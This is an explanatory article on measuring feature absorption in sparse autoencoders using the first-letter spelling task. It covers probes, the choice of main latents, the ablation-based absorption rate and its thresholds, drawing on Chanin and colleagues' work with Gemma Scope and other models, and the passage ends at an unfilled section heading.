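# Measuring feature absorption in sparse autoencoders with first-letter spelling and other known hierarchies

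## What feature absorption is and why spelling is used to measure it

Feature absorption is a fault in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a language model's internal activity into nameable concepts. One unit of the autoencoder seems to represent a general concept, such as "this word starts with S", and fires on nearly every word that fits. On a few words, such as "short", it fails to fire, and a more specific unit for that word represents the general concept instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the fault and introduced a test for it. The test uses spelling because a word's first letter is indisputable and easier to check than most concepts inside a language model.

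### Activations, latents and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model keeps a long vector of numbers, and every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and its values at a given layer the model's activations. A common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that the model stores a concept as a direction in the space of activations, so that the activation vector has a component along that direction whenever the concept is present. The directions can overlap slightly, which lets the model store far more concepts than the vector has entries. This is called superposition, and because of it a single entry of the vector rarely means anything by itself.

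A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It turns an activation vector *a* into a much longer list *f*, most of it zeros, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

f = σ(W_enc · a + b_enc)

â = W_dec · f + b_dec

Each entry of *f* is the activation of one latent, meaning how strongly it fires. To compute it, the SAE takes the dot product of the activation vector and the latent's encoder direction (its row in W_enc), adds a bias, and applies a nonlinearity σ, typically a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The latent then adds its decoder direction (its column in W_dec) to the reconstruction â in proportion to how strongly it fires. In most modern SAEs, the encoder and decoder directions can differ, and absorption depends on this.

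An SAE is trained to reconstruct *a* accurately using few latents. Some SAEs are trained with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of all latent activations. TopK SAEs instead keep the few strongest latents and discard the rest. The average number of latents active on one token is the SAE's L0, and the number of latents in its dictionary is its width. One SAE that Chanin and colleagues examined has a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59. It comes from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models.

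Earlier papers often used "feature" both for the units of an SAE and for the concepts those units were supposed to capture. Chanin and colleagues call the units "latents" and reserve "feature" for a concept that the model itself represents, whether or not a latent tracks it. Absorption is hard to define without this distinction, because it occurs when a feature is present but the latent that seems to track it is off.

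Once a latent appears to track a feature, one can grade it as a classifier. Suppose a vocabulary holds 100 words that start with S, and a latent fires on 80 words, of which 72 start with S. Its precision, the share of the words it fires on that start with S, is 72/80, or 0.90. Its recall, the share of S-words it fires on, is 72/100, or 0.72, and this is the measure that absorption lowers. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.80.

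A latent's low recall proves little unless the activations contain the relevant information. Researchers check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier (usually logistic regression) trained on activations with correct labels. The direction the probe learns, called the probe direction, is the best available estimate of where the model stores the feature. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe restricted to k selected latents, which helps identify the latents that matter for a given feature. Probes show what information can be extracted from the activations, but the model may not use that information. Researchers test whether it does with ablation, in which they set a latent's activation to zero, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the output changes.

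### A parent, a child and two ways to encode them

Two features form a hierarchy when one (the child) implies the other (the parent), but the parent can occur without the child. For example, the feature "is the word 'short'" implies "starts with S", but many other words also start with S. An SAE with one latent for each feature can represent the pair in two ways.

| | Encoder: when the latent fires | Decoder: what it writes |
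|---|---|---|
| Clean solution, parent latent | on every word that starts with S | "starts with S" |
| Clean solution, child latent | on "short" | "short" |
| Absorbed solution, parent latent | on words that start with S, except "short" | "starts with S" |
| Absorbed solution, child latent | on "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |

In the absorbed solution, the parent's decoder and the child's encoder are still correct. But the parent's encoder no longer makes the parent latent fire on the child's words, and the child's decoder now includes the "starts with S" direction. The reconstruction loses nothing, because the child latent supplies that direction when the parent latent doesn't fire. This makes the fault easy to overlook. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the text on which it fires most strongly, and for this parent latent every such text would show a word starting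 with S, while the S words it misses would not appear. Chanin and colleagues raise the case of a latent that seems to track deceptive behaviour but fails to fire on some instances of it, which would matter much more than a missed spelling.

Their proof that absorption pays can be followed with two features and a little arithmetic. Let f₁ be the parent and f₂ the child, two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. An input with only the parent is the vector f₁, and an input with both is f₁ + f₂. The child never occurs alone. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

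- the parent latent has encoder f₁ − δf₂ and decoder f₁;
- the child latent has encoder f₂ and decoder f₂ + δf₁.

At δ = 0 this is the clean solution. On an input with both features each latent fires at 1, and their total activation is 2. Now take δ = 0.7 and the same input:

parent latent: (f₁ − 0.7f₂) · (f₁ + f₂) = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3

child latent: f₂ · (f₁ + f₂) = 1

reconstruction: 0.3f₁ + (f₂ + 0.7f₁) = f₁ + f₂

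The reconstruction is still perfect, and the total activation has fallen from 2 to 1.3. At δ = 1, the parent latent doesn't activate on the joint input, and the total is 1. When only the parent is present, the parent latent activates at 1 and the child latent at 0 for any value of δ. Every increase in δ therefore lowers the L1 penalty, as long as the child sometimes occurs. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but it also benefits because an active latent no longer needed for "starts with S" can reconstruct something else.

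### Full and partial absorption, and feature splitting

The algebra compares SAEs within one hand-picked family, and by itself it leaves open whether training finds the absorbed solution. A follow-up post by the same team, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, tried it on artificial data with four known features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four latents. With features that occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The team then let one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only together with another that was present in 25%. After training, the parent's latent fired at 0.99 when the parent was alone and at 0 when both were present. The child's latent fired at 1.42 on the joint input. (That is close to √2, the length of f₁ + f₂, as one would expect if the child's decoder direction points along the sum and has length 1. It is still well below the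 total of 2 that the clean solution costs.)

This is full absorption, in which the parent latent is off. It came from data in which every feature always had the same strength, and real activations are unlikely to be so regular. When the team let the parent's strength vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the parent latent no longer switched off every time. It fired at 1.14 on the parent alone. With the child also present, it fired at 0.20 when the parent had strength 1.00, at 0.10 when the strength was 0.90, and not at all when it was 0.75, while the child latent stayed at 1.37 throughout. The child latent writes the parent and child directions in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent supplies any parent strength that is missing. Cases in which the parent latent fires, but more weakly than it should, are called partial absorption. The setting δ = 0.7 above is another example.

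For the same parent and child, an SAE can show full absorption on one input and partial absorption on another. A test that counts only cases where the parent latent is completely off will therefore miss some absorption. Chanin and colleagues accepted this for their main metric because a latent that is completely off has clearly failed as a classifier. They also describe a looser variant for measuring the overall level of absorption.

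Feature splitting is different, although Chanin and colleagues class absorption as a harmful form of it. In ordinary splitting, a concept that has one latent in a narrow SAE has several in a wider one, each with a meaning that a person can recognise: "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 0 they found two latents for the letter L, one firing on tokens that start with lower-case l and the other on tokens that start with upper-case L. Neither catches every L-word. But both are about the letter and nothing else, and together they do the job that one latent might have done. The practical difference is in the repair. With splitting, one counts both latents as main latents for "starts with L" and recall recovers. With absorption, what remains is a latent for "starts with L, with exceptions", plus latents such as one for "lion" that mix the animal with its initial.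 To restore recall one would have to add the absorbing latents one by one, and each of them is mostly about something else. (A parent latent can also go wrong because the SAE is too narrow to keep correlated features apart, a separate fault called feature hedging.)

### Why first letters

Chanin and colleagues, working in the LASR Labs research programme, discovered absorption while testing whether SAE latents could identify first letters as well as linear probes do. The latents did worse, and the team identified absorption as the explanation. Chanin posted the paper, *A is for Absorption*, on 22 September 2024 and revised it three times that month. A workshop version at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference presented the spelling task as a case study in evaluating SAEs, with absorption as one finding among others. The evidence at that stage came from one model, Gemma-2-2B, and one type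 of SAE, and the team listed toy models as future work. The later version adds toy models, the δ proof, and results from SAEs trained on two more models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was the first talk in the NeurIPS session *Oral 4A Language Model 2* on 4 December 2025.

The spelling task has remained central mainly because its labels are easy to produce and unambiguous. A few lines of code can assign every alphabetic token in a vocabulary its first letter, with no annotators and no borderline cases. A supposed sentiment latent might not activate on a sentence because the sentence wasn't clearly positive, but an "S" latent that doesn't activate on "short" has missed a word that starts with S.

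Every alphabetic token also implies its first letter without exception. "Short" starts with S in every context, so spelling provides 26 parent features with thousands of children. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* shows why exceptions matter by letting the child feature occur without its parent 5% of the time. The parent latent then fired at 0.61 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when only the parent was. It stopped firing in those joint cases only after the L1 coefficient was raised from 0.005 to 0.02. Exceptions therefore seem to weaken absorption, which makes it harder to tell whether a weakly firing parent latent reflects the SAE or a loose hierarchy.

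A test of this kind also needs a model that can do the task. That can't be assumed for spelling, because the model receives "short" as a single token (an item from its vocabulary) rather than as five letters. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained small models on altered text to study where information about letters comes from. A probe on the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) could tell whether a token contained a given letter with 66.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they replaced each token with a fixed random string, which removes the link between spelling and meaning, accuracy fell to 53.8%. Some of a model's information about letters therefore seems to come from that link, and Sato and Sasano trace another part to the tokenizer's rules for splitting text.

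Gemma-2-2B, given ten worked examples in its prompt, names the first letter of both short and long tokens with high accuracy, but it spells whole tokens less accurately as they get longer. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) found the same pattern in four models of around seven billion parameters. All four produced the first character of a token correctly more than 94% of the time, but accuracy fell at each later position, so a test built on third letters would have been much less reliable. Accuracy on whole tokens ranged from 94.41% for LLaMA3-8B down to 58.86% for Amber-6.7B.

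Hiraoka and Inui used a nonlinear probe on the embeddings because a linear one could not extract the letters. This is awkward for absorption tests, which assume a linear direction. Chanin and colleagues, however, cite earlier work on another model, GPT-J, in which linear probes on the embeddings did about as well as nonlinear ones. The disagreement probably matters little here, because absorption tests use residual stream activations from later layers, and researchers can check whether the linear probe works there. They need to do this for each letter.

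The last advantage is that the answer is one token long, which makes it much clearer what to measure than if the answer were several words. The prompt contains a few solved examples of the form "tartan has the first letter: T" and ends with "dog has the first letter:", after which the model should produce "D". Researchers apply the SAE at the token "dog", switch off a latent, and measure how far the model's score for "D" falls relative to the other 25 letters.

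### What the choice of letters leaves untested

These conveniences also make first letters unusual concepts. The label depends only on the token, so the task cannot show how absorption works when a feature depends on context, as sarcasm and deception do. The hierarchy has a single level, and each word has only one parent, its first letter, whereas most concepts have several. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) illustrates absorption with "India implies Asia", but India is also a country and a former British colony, and a latent for India could absorb any of these features or none. Everyday hierarchies also have exceptions, so if the toy result carries over to real models, first letters may show more absorption than these looser hierarchies.

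The letter task has become the standard even though researchers know about these gaps. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for comparing SAEs, adopted it for its absorption score, so a good score there reflects performance on letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) runs both the letter test and an extension to families of concepts, and reports the two scores separately. That caution seems right, since nothing in the letter task shows that the two must agree.

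Every version of the test also requires a parent feature that someone has already named and labelled. Chanin and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that many features of interest in a language model have no such clear-cut labels. A latent that misses cases would do the most harm for a feature like deception, which has no vocabulary list to check the latent against.

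## Preparing the labels, the probe and the main latents

Researchers test for absorption by looking for words on which a latent should have fired but did not. This requires correct labels, evidence that the model's activations encode the first letter, and a defensible choice of the latent or latents that should fire. An error in any of these can be mistaken for absorption or hide it.

### Tokens and prompt

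Chanin and colleagues use the tokens in the model's vocabulary made up only of English letters, in upper or lower case, with or without a leading space. Tokenizers usually assign a word different tokens with and without the leading space, so "dog" and " dog" are separate entries, both labelled D. The letters-only rule excludes tokens with digits, punctuation, accented letters or other scripts, because their first letter could be disputed. It keeps word fragments such as "ing".

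Researchers then put each token in the unsolved last line of the spelling prompt, after solved examples for words such as "tartan" and "mirth". For "dog", the model gives its answer after the final colon, but researchers read the activations earlier, at "dog" itself. A results file for *SAEBench* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists this as position −6 because "dog" is the sixth token from the end. Gemma-2-2B processes text from left to right, so at "dog" it has not yet reached the words "has the first letter", and only the solved examples indicate that a spelling question is coming.

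The prompt is useful only if the model can do the task. Chanin and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on every token in the probes' validation set, using prompts with ten solved examples drawn at random from the vocabulary. The model's first-letter accuracy was high at every token length.

A model that spells badly can make an SAE appear to have less absorption than it does. In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák varied first-letter accuracy by changing the number of solved examples and corrupting some of them. As accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.97, the absorption rate under the ablation metric rose from 0.011 to 0.030, while the projection metric stayed near 0.60. This is one blog post and the ablation rates are small, but the direction makes sense because the ablation metric depends on the model's answer, and switching off a latent will not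 change that answer much if the model is mostly guessing.

The check is to grade the model on the same prompts and tokens before applying the SAE. Chanin and colleagues' code includes a SpellingGrader class for this, according to the copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The model can score well on average and still get some tokens wrong. Watkins and Bloom (2023), in *Linear encoding of character level information in GPT-J*, noted that GPT-J spelled some tokens more accurately than others. For an ablation test, it therefore seems safer to set aside the tokens whose first letter the model gets wrong, or at least to report them separately.

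### One probe per letter

The probe for each letter is a logistic regression. For S, it computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

where *a* is the activation vector at the word's token and *p* is the estimated probability that the word starts with S. Training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*, and *w* gives the probe direction. Watkins and Bloom had earlier trained 26 linear probes on GPT-J's token embeddings, but theirs detected a letter anywhere in the token. Chanin and colleagues' probes detect only the first letter, and the team trained them on residual stream activations at many layers.

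The team trained the probes on 80% of the tokens and kept 20% for testing. All their evaluations, including those of the SAEs, use only the held-out tokens. Holding out tokens matters most for rare letters. Activation vectors in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, so each probe has 2,304 weights. In the Hugging Face file, which covers layer 12 of that model, the probe for X correctly identified just 103 tokens. With so many weights, a probe could probably separate a hundred arbitrary training tokens from all the others, whether or not the model stores anything about X, but it could not do the same on tokens it had never seen.

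Plain accuracy would be a poor measure of these probes. The probes in that file correctly identified 32,705 tokens across all 26 letters, and about 0.3% of those tokens began with X. A useless probe that classified every token as not beginning with X would be more than 99% accurate. F1 avoids this problem because such a probe has a recall of zero.

Absorption scores count only tokens that the probe classifies correctly, so a probe with low recall leaves a smaller and probably easier set of words. If the probe direction is off, the latent that best matches it may also be the wrong one. The usual safeguard is a minimum F1. The settings in the Hugging Face file set it at 0.6, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise averages only over letters whose probes score above 0.6. This threshold is lenient, since a probe for S with precision and recall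 both at 0.6 misses four in ten words that start with S. Publishing each probe's F1 would show which letters barely meet the threshold.

Even with a good probe, a rare letter has few test cases. The file's average gives each letter equal weight, so the 103 X tokens count for as much as the 2,860 S tokens. The absorption test flagged two of the X tokens, a rate of 1.9%, but treating the tokens as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 7%. Leaving out Q, X, Y and Z moves the average only from 3.7% to 3.8%, so rare letters have little effect on it, though a claim about X alone would be much less reliable.

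### Choosing the main latent

Once the probe is trained, the next step is to find the latent that is meant to classify the same property. Chanin and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the probe direction and each latent's encoder direction, then take the latent with the highest value. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The encoder is the natural choice because it determines when a latent fires, and the latent is being used here as a classifier.

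Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, and even the best match among 16,000 random directions would usually be below 0.1. In the real SAEs, one latent, or at most a couple, stood out clearly for each letter.

A main latent need not have a cosine near 1, because absorption itself lowers the value. In the two-feature algebra of the previous section, the parent latent under full absorption has encoder f₁ − f₂, and its cosine with the parent direction f₁ is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If three children at right angles to each other were absorbed, the encoder would be f₁ − f₂ − f₃ − f₄ and the cosine would be 0.5. It would still be the right latent, because the gap between its cosine and those of the other latents identifies it. A fixed minimum cosine could therefore exclude the latents that absorption has affected most.

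The alternative is k = 1 sparse probing, which uses the latents' activations and the labels. Researchers train a logistic regression on all the latents, with an L1 penalty (coefficient 0.01) that pushes most of the weights towards zero, and choose the latent with the largest positive weight. Chanin and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical results, and they expect any reasonable method would usually find the same latent. They used cosine similarity for single latents because it is simpler and needs less computation.

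Running both methods is still worthwhile because sparse probing never uses the probe direction, so a bad probe cannot distort its results in the same way. If the methods select different latents for one letter, the probe may be weak, or the letter may have more than one good latent.

### Counting split latents

A letter sometimes needs more than one main latent. In a layer 0 SAE with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 105, latent 7112 fires on words starting with lower-case l and latent 7657 on words starting with upper-case L. If researchers counted only 7112 as a main latent, every capitalised L-word would look like a failure. Because 7657 fires on those words and adds the "starts with L" direction, much as an absorbing latent does, this ordinary split would be measured as a great deal of absorption.

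To prevent this, Chanin and colleagues rank the latents by their weights in the L1-penalised regression and train a new probe on the top k of them. They increase k one at a time, up to 15, and whenever F1 rises by more than 0.03, they count the added latent as another main latent. For L, adding a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later step added less than 0.01. For N, which has no such split in this SAE, every step added less than 0.01.

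The team chose 0.03 after inspecting latents by hand, and reports that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well. The range is probably this wide because a true split covers a large share of a letter's words, while an absorbing latent for one word covers only a few tokens, such as "short" with and without a space or in capitals. Suppose the main latent has perfect precision and a recall of 0.70, which gives an F1 of 0.824, and a second latent adds five tokens that the first misses. The table uses the token counts from the Hugging Face file.

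| Letter | Tokens the probe identified | Rise in recall from five tokens | Rise in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2,860 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Z | 242 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Q | 177 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| Y | 167 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| X | 103 | 0.049 | 0.033 |

The choice of threshold hardly matters for common letters, but it can change the result for the rarest ones. For S, a latent for a single word falls far short of any threshold in the range. For X, the same five tokens would clear a threshold of 0.03, so the rule would count an absorbing latent as a main latent and the test would miss that case of absorption.

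One check is to repeat the count at 0.01 and 0.05 and see which letters change. Another is to read the text on which an added latent fires. A split latent should fire on many unrelated words with the same first letter, while an absorbing latent fires mostly on one word and its variants. The added latent's cosine similarity with the probe is a further hint, since Chanin and colleagues report values of around 0.05 to 0.15 for most absorbing latents, well below the value for a typical main latent.

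How often letters split depends on the SAE. Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter in sparser SAEs. The SAE in the Hugging Face file, with a width of 32,768, had exactly one main latent for every letter when the threshold was 0.03 and k ran up to 10. Researchers therefore have to select the main latents again for each SAE.

### How well single latents classify

Chanin and colleagues compared the probe with the best single latent for each letter in every Gemma Scope residual stream SAE with a width of about 16,000 or 65,000. The SAEs' F1 scores varied widely, but none matched the probe's.

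Sparsity accounts for much of the variation. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall. The S latent, for example, fired almost only on words that start with S, but it missed many of them. Latents in SAEs with a high L0 caught most of the right words but also fired on many wrong ones. The team used F1 as its main measure because so many SAEs had either high precision and low recall or the reverse.

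F1 treats false positives and missed words alike, which is a drawback here. A latent with precision 0.95 and recall 0.40 has an F1 of 0.56, and so does a latent with precision 0.40 and recall 0.95. Only the first leaves much room for absorption, since absorption shows up as missed words. Anyone preparing an absorption test should therefore look at recall separately. Low recall is not proof of absorption, because a latent can miss words for other reasons, and identifying the cause takes a further test.

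Averaged over letters, F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as optimal settings. Rare letters such as Z had their highest F1 in the SAEs with the lowest L0, while others had theirs at around 30 to 50. No single SAE gives every letter its best latent, so a comparison based on a few letters could favour one SAE because of the letters chosen.

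Comparing the SAE with the probe seems fair for this purpose, even though only the probe was trained on first-letter labels. Chanin and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that a latent counts as interpretable only if it behaves as a person would expect after looking at what activates it. Someone who labels a latent "starts with S" will rely on it to fire on S-words, however the SAE was trained. Latent 6510 in the layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59 looks like an S latent and has an F1 of 0.81, yet it does not fire on "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell.

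The team also tested whether the model uses these latents. They set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero, raised the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its average activation on words starting with that letter, and measured how far the model's prediction moved to the new letter. Across layers 0 to 9, this worked better with narrower SAEs, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, the new letter substantially replaced the old one. So the main latents influence the model's answer and don't merely correlate with spelling.

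These are averages, though, and the edit changed the prediction completely for some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption could explain some of this variation. If the main latent is already inactive on a word, setting it to zero changes nothing, and whichever latent supplies the first letter there still does so.

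## Testing for absorption by ablating latents

Chanin and colleagues based their absorption test on the steps they took to trace the missing first-letter information for "short" to a particular latent. They used the Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59, in which latent 6510 tracks "starts with S". In a prompt containing a series of S-words, latent 6510 fired on all of them except "short", where latent 1085 fired instead. Latent 1085 fires on variants of that word, such as "SHORT", so anyone naming it from its examples would call it a latent for "short".

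The silence of latent 6510 shows only that it is an unreliable classifier. The activations contain the word's first letter, but the SAE might simply have failed to reconstruct it. The team therefore checked whether latent 1085 writes the "starts with S" direction. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. However, latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does, presumably on other S-words, since 6510 is off here. If both decoder directions have length 1, the amount each latent adds along the probe direction is its activation times its cosine. Taking latent 6510's usual activation as 1:

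latent 6510 on another S-word: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

latent 1085 on "short": 5 × 0.12 = 0.6

The two latents therefore contribute about the same amount of "starts with S", although a search for high cosines would probably miss latent 1085. This shows that the SAE has kept the first-letter information, but the model might not be using it.

The team switched off each latent in turn at "short" and measured how far the model's logit for S, the raw score it converts into a probability, fell relative to those of the other letters. Switching off latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5, so the model's answer clearly depends on latent 1085. A fall of 6 divides the probability of S, relative to that of a typical wrong letter, by about 400.

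That result still has an innocent explanation. Latent 1085 also represents the word itself, and the model may need to know which word it is reading before it can name the first letter. The team tested this by removing the "starts with S" component from the latent before ablating it. If *d* is the latent's decoder direction and *p* is the probe direction, scaled to length 1, the part that remains is

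d′ = d − (d · p)p

With a cosine of 0.12, *d′* keeps more than 99% of the length of *d*. If the model needed latent 1085 to identify the word, removing *d′* should still have damaged the answer. Removing it had no significant effect, so the small "starts with S" component was responsible for the original result.

### Scoring the model's answer

The general test uses the same score as the "short" experiment. For a word whose correct first letter is *y*, Chanin and colleagues compute

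m = g[y] − (1/25) · Σ g[l]

where *g* holds the logits for the model's next token after the final colon, and the sum runs over the 25 wrong capital letters. If the logit for S is 20 and the others average 11, then *m* is 9. Subtracting the average means that a change affecting all 26 letters equally leaves the score unchanged.

A latent's ablation effect is *m* before the ablation minus *m* after it, so a positive effect means that the model did better with the latent on. (The paper's algorithm uses this sign, but its prose calls harmful ablations negative, which can confuse anyone comparing the two.)

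An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and feeding it to the model could change the answer before anyone had ablated a latent. The team avoids this by adding back the SAE error term, which is the difference between the original activation vector and the reconstruction:

ε = a − â

With the error term included, the model receives exactly *a* before the ablation. Ablating latent *i* removes only its contribution, so the model then receives *a* − fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ is the latent's activation and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Any first-letter information that the SAE failed to reconstruct still reaches the model through the error term. If most of a word's first-letter information is there, no single latent will have a large effect, and the test will not count the word as absorbed.

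Exact ablation takes one run of the model for every active latent on every token. With 59 active latents and up to 200 tokens for each of 26 letters, that could mean about 307,000 runs for one SAE. The team instead uses integrated gradients, a faster approximation. A gradient measures how much *m* changes when a latent's activation changes slightly, and one backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the latents at once. The method averages these gradients at several points between a baseline (here, zero activation) and the actual activation:

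effect of latent i ≈ fᵢ × average of ∂m/∂fᵢ along the path

Averaging the gradients helps when the model's response levels off. A latent may fire so strongly that a slight change in its activation makes no difference, even though switching it off would change the answer. The gradient at the actual activation would not reflect this effect, so the average also includes gradients taken at activations nearer zero, which would. The result is still an estimate, and it can differ from the exact ablation effect when latents interact.

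### Calculating the absorption rate

For each letter, the test starts with the probe and the main latents described in the previous section. The remaining steps are:

1. Collect the held-out tokens that start with the letter and that the probe classifies correctly.
2. Keep those on which every main latent is off. These are the false negatives.
3. If there are more than 200, choose 200 at random.
4. Estimate the ablation effect of each latent on each chosen token.
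5. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.
6. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens from step 1, scaling up first if step 3 took a sample.

Written as a formula, the rate is

absorption rate = absorptions / probe true positives

The test uses only words that the probe gets right because, as *SAEBench* explains for its own version of the test, it would be unfair to expect the main latents to detect a feature that the probe can't.

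The cosine condition is a weak filter. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, about 12% of random directions would have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. Chanin and colleagues use it mainly to quickly discard latents that are obviously unrelated to the letter. Most of the evidence comes from the second condition, which requires one latent to matter much more than the rest.

Some invented cases show how the conditions work together:

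| Main latents | Largest effect | Next largest | Cosine of top latent | Absorbed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 6.2 | 0.3 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Off | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Off | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | No, the cosine is too low |
| Off | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.10 | No, the lead is too small |
| One fires weakly | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.11 | No, the token fails step 2 |

Another invented example shows how the rate is calculated. The probe correctly identifies 1,000 tokens that start with S, and the main latents are off on 300 of them. Researchers test 200 of the 300 and find absorption in 40, or 20%. Applying that share to all 300 gives an estimated 60 absorptions, so the rate is 60/1,000, or 6%. This estimate is somewhat uncertain because the other 100 tokens weren't tested, and its 95% interval is about 5% to 7%.

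In this example the main latents miss 30% of the words, but the absorption rate is only 6%, which leaves 240 of the estimated failures unexplained. Some of these may be a form of absorption that the test doesn't count, and others may have a different cause. A low absorption rate therefore doesn't mean that the main latents have high recall. Reporting the share of false negatives that count as absorbed (here 20%) alongside the standard rate shows how much of the missing recall is explained by absorption.

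### What Chanin and colleagues found

The team ran the test on Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 0 to 17, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. They found no obvious pattern by layer.

The L0 result fits the idea that sparsity causes absorption. Width probably matters because an SAE needs a latent for "short" before that latent can absorb anything, and a wider SAE has room for latents for more individual words.

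In a later replication on layer 12 SAEs of width 16,000, Dvořák measured an absorption rate of 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445, but he doesn't specify in his post which absorption metric he used.

A high L0 doesn't solve the problem. Main latents in those SAEs tend to fire on many words that start with other letters, and a latent can avoid absorption by firing too often. A main latent that fired on every token would have an absorption rate of zero but be useless as a classifier. Chanin and colleagues conclude that adjusting width and sparsity may help but doesn't fully remove absorption.

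Absorption rates also varied widely by letter, and the letters affected differed between SAEs. This suggests that the variation comes from how each SAE was trained rather than from the model or the word list, which might have produced high rates for the same few letters every time. However, the letter results cover 18 layers, so some of the variation may come from differences between layers. In either case, a low average rate for an SAE does not justify trusting its latent for a particular letter.

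The Gemma Scope SAEs all use JumpReLU, a nonlinearity that keeps a latent at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. This threshold might be what stops the main latents from firing. To see whether absorption occurred in other types of SAE, the team trained its own on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It trained SAEs with a standard L1 penalty for both models, and also TopK SAEs for Llama.

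| Model | L0 | Share of activation variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 25 to 50 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27 to 110 | 0.74 to 0.89 |

Absorption appeared in both models and both types of SAE, so JumpReLU cannot be the only cause. The results provide little evidence about which type is better, because Chanin and colleagues trained only a few SAEs and their L0 values differed. They attribute the small number to limited computing resources and say they only wanted to establish that absorption occurs across architectures.

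### How much the thresholds matter

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases by hand, and other values might have given different results. They expect almost any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05 to work equally well. Most of the absorbing latents they detected had cosines of about 0.05 to 0.15, so moving the threshold between 0 and 0.05 would exclude few of them.

They also expect any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 to work about as well as 1.0. The "short" case, which they present as typical, supports this because its lead was more than 5, so it would pass at any of those values. But a few clear cases cannot show how many tokens lie near the threshold. The team based both ranges on inspecting examples rather than on comparing absorption rates at different settings.

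They did compare rates under a different version of the score. Instead of subtracting the average logit of the wrong letters, it subtracts the highest:

m_max = g[y] − max g[l]

The two scores can differ when an ablation sharply raises the logit of one wrong letter. Suppose S and T have equal logits, the logit for T rises by 10, and the other logits don't change. The average logit of the 25 wrong letters rises by 0.4, so *m* falls by 0.4. If T was already the highest wrong letter, *m_max* falls by 10. Such shifts seem rare in practice. Across Gemma Scope layers 0 to 3, absorption rates under the two scores followed nearly identical curves, with slightly lower rates under *m*.

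The required lead of 1.0 logits needs more care when the test is applied to a new model, because the lead is fixed and the same ablation may have a smaller effect in a model that is less confident in its spelling. Two models with the same amount of absorption could then have different measured rates. Researchers can check for this without running new ablations by recounting the results with leads of 0.5 and 3.0. If the ranking of the SAEs changes, the threshold is affecting the comparison.

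### Why the test stops at layer 17

The model answers at the prompt's final colon, so attention, which copies information between token positions, has to move the first-letter information there from "dog". Chanin and colleagues used activation patching to look for the layer where this happens. Activation patching replaces activations at a chosen layer and position and measures the change in the output. On a sample prompt, the information moved at around layer 18.

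After that point, ablating a latent at "dog" has little effect because the model no longer needs to read the letter from that position. The test would then detect almost no absorption even if the SAE had a lot of it, so it can't be used on the last eight of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers (layers 18 to 25). The team believes absorption continues in those layers but has no causal evidence.

Moving the ablation to the final colon would not solve the problem. The activations there may represent "the answer is S", but the latent for "short" may not fire at that position. The experiment would then test how the SAE represents the answer rather than whether a latent for one word has absorbed that word's first letter.

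The limit at layer 17 applies to Gemma-2-2B on this task. In other models, the information about the letter may move at an earlier or later layer, so researchers should run the patching experiment on several prompts before comparing layers in a new model. The move may also be gradual, in which case the absorption rates measured just before the cutoff could already be too low.

### Errors within the usable layers

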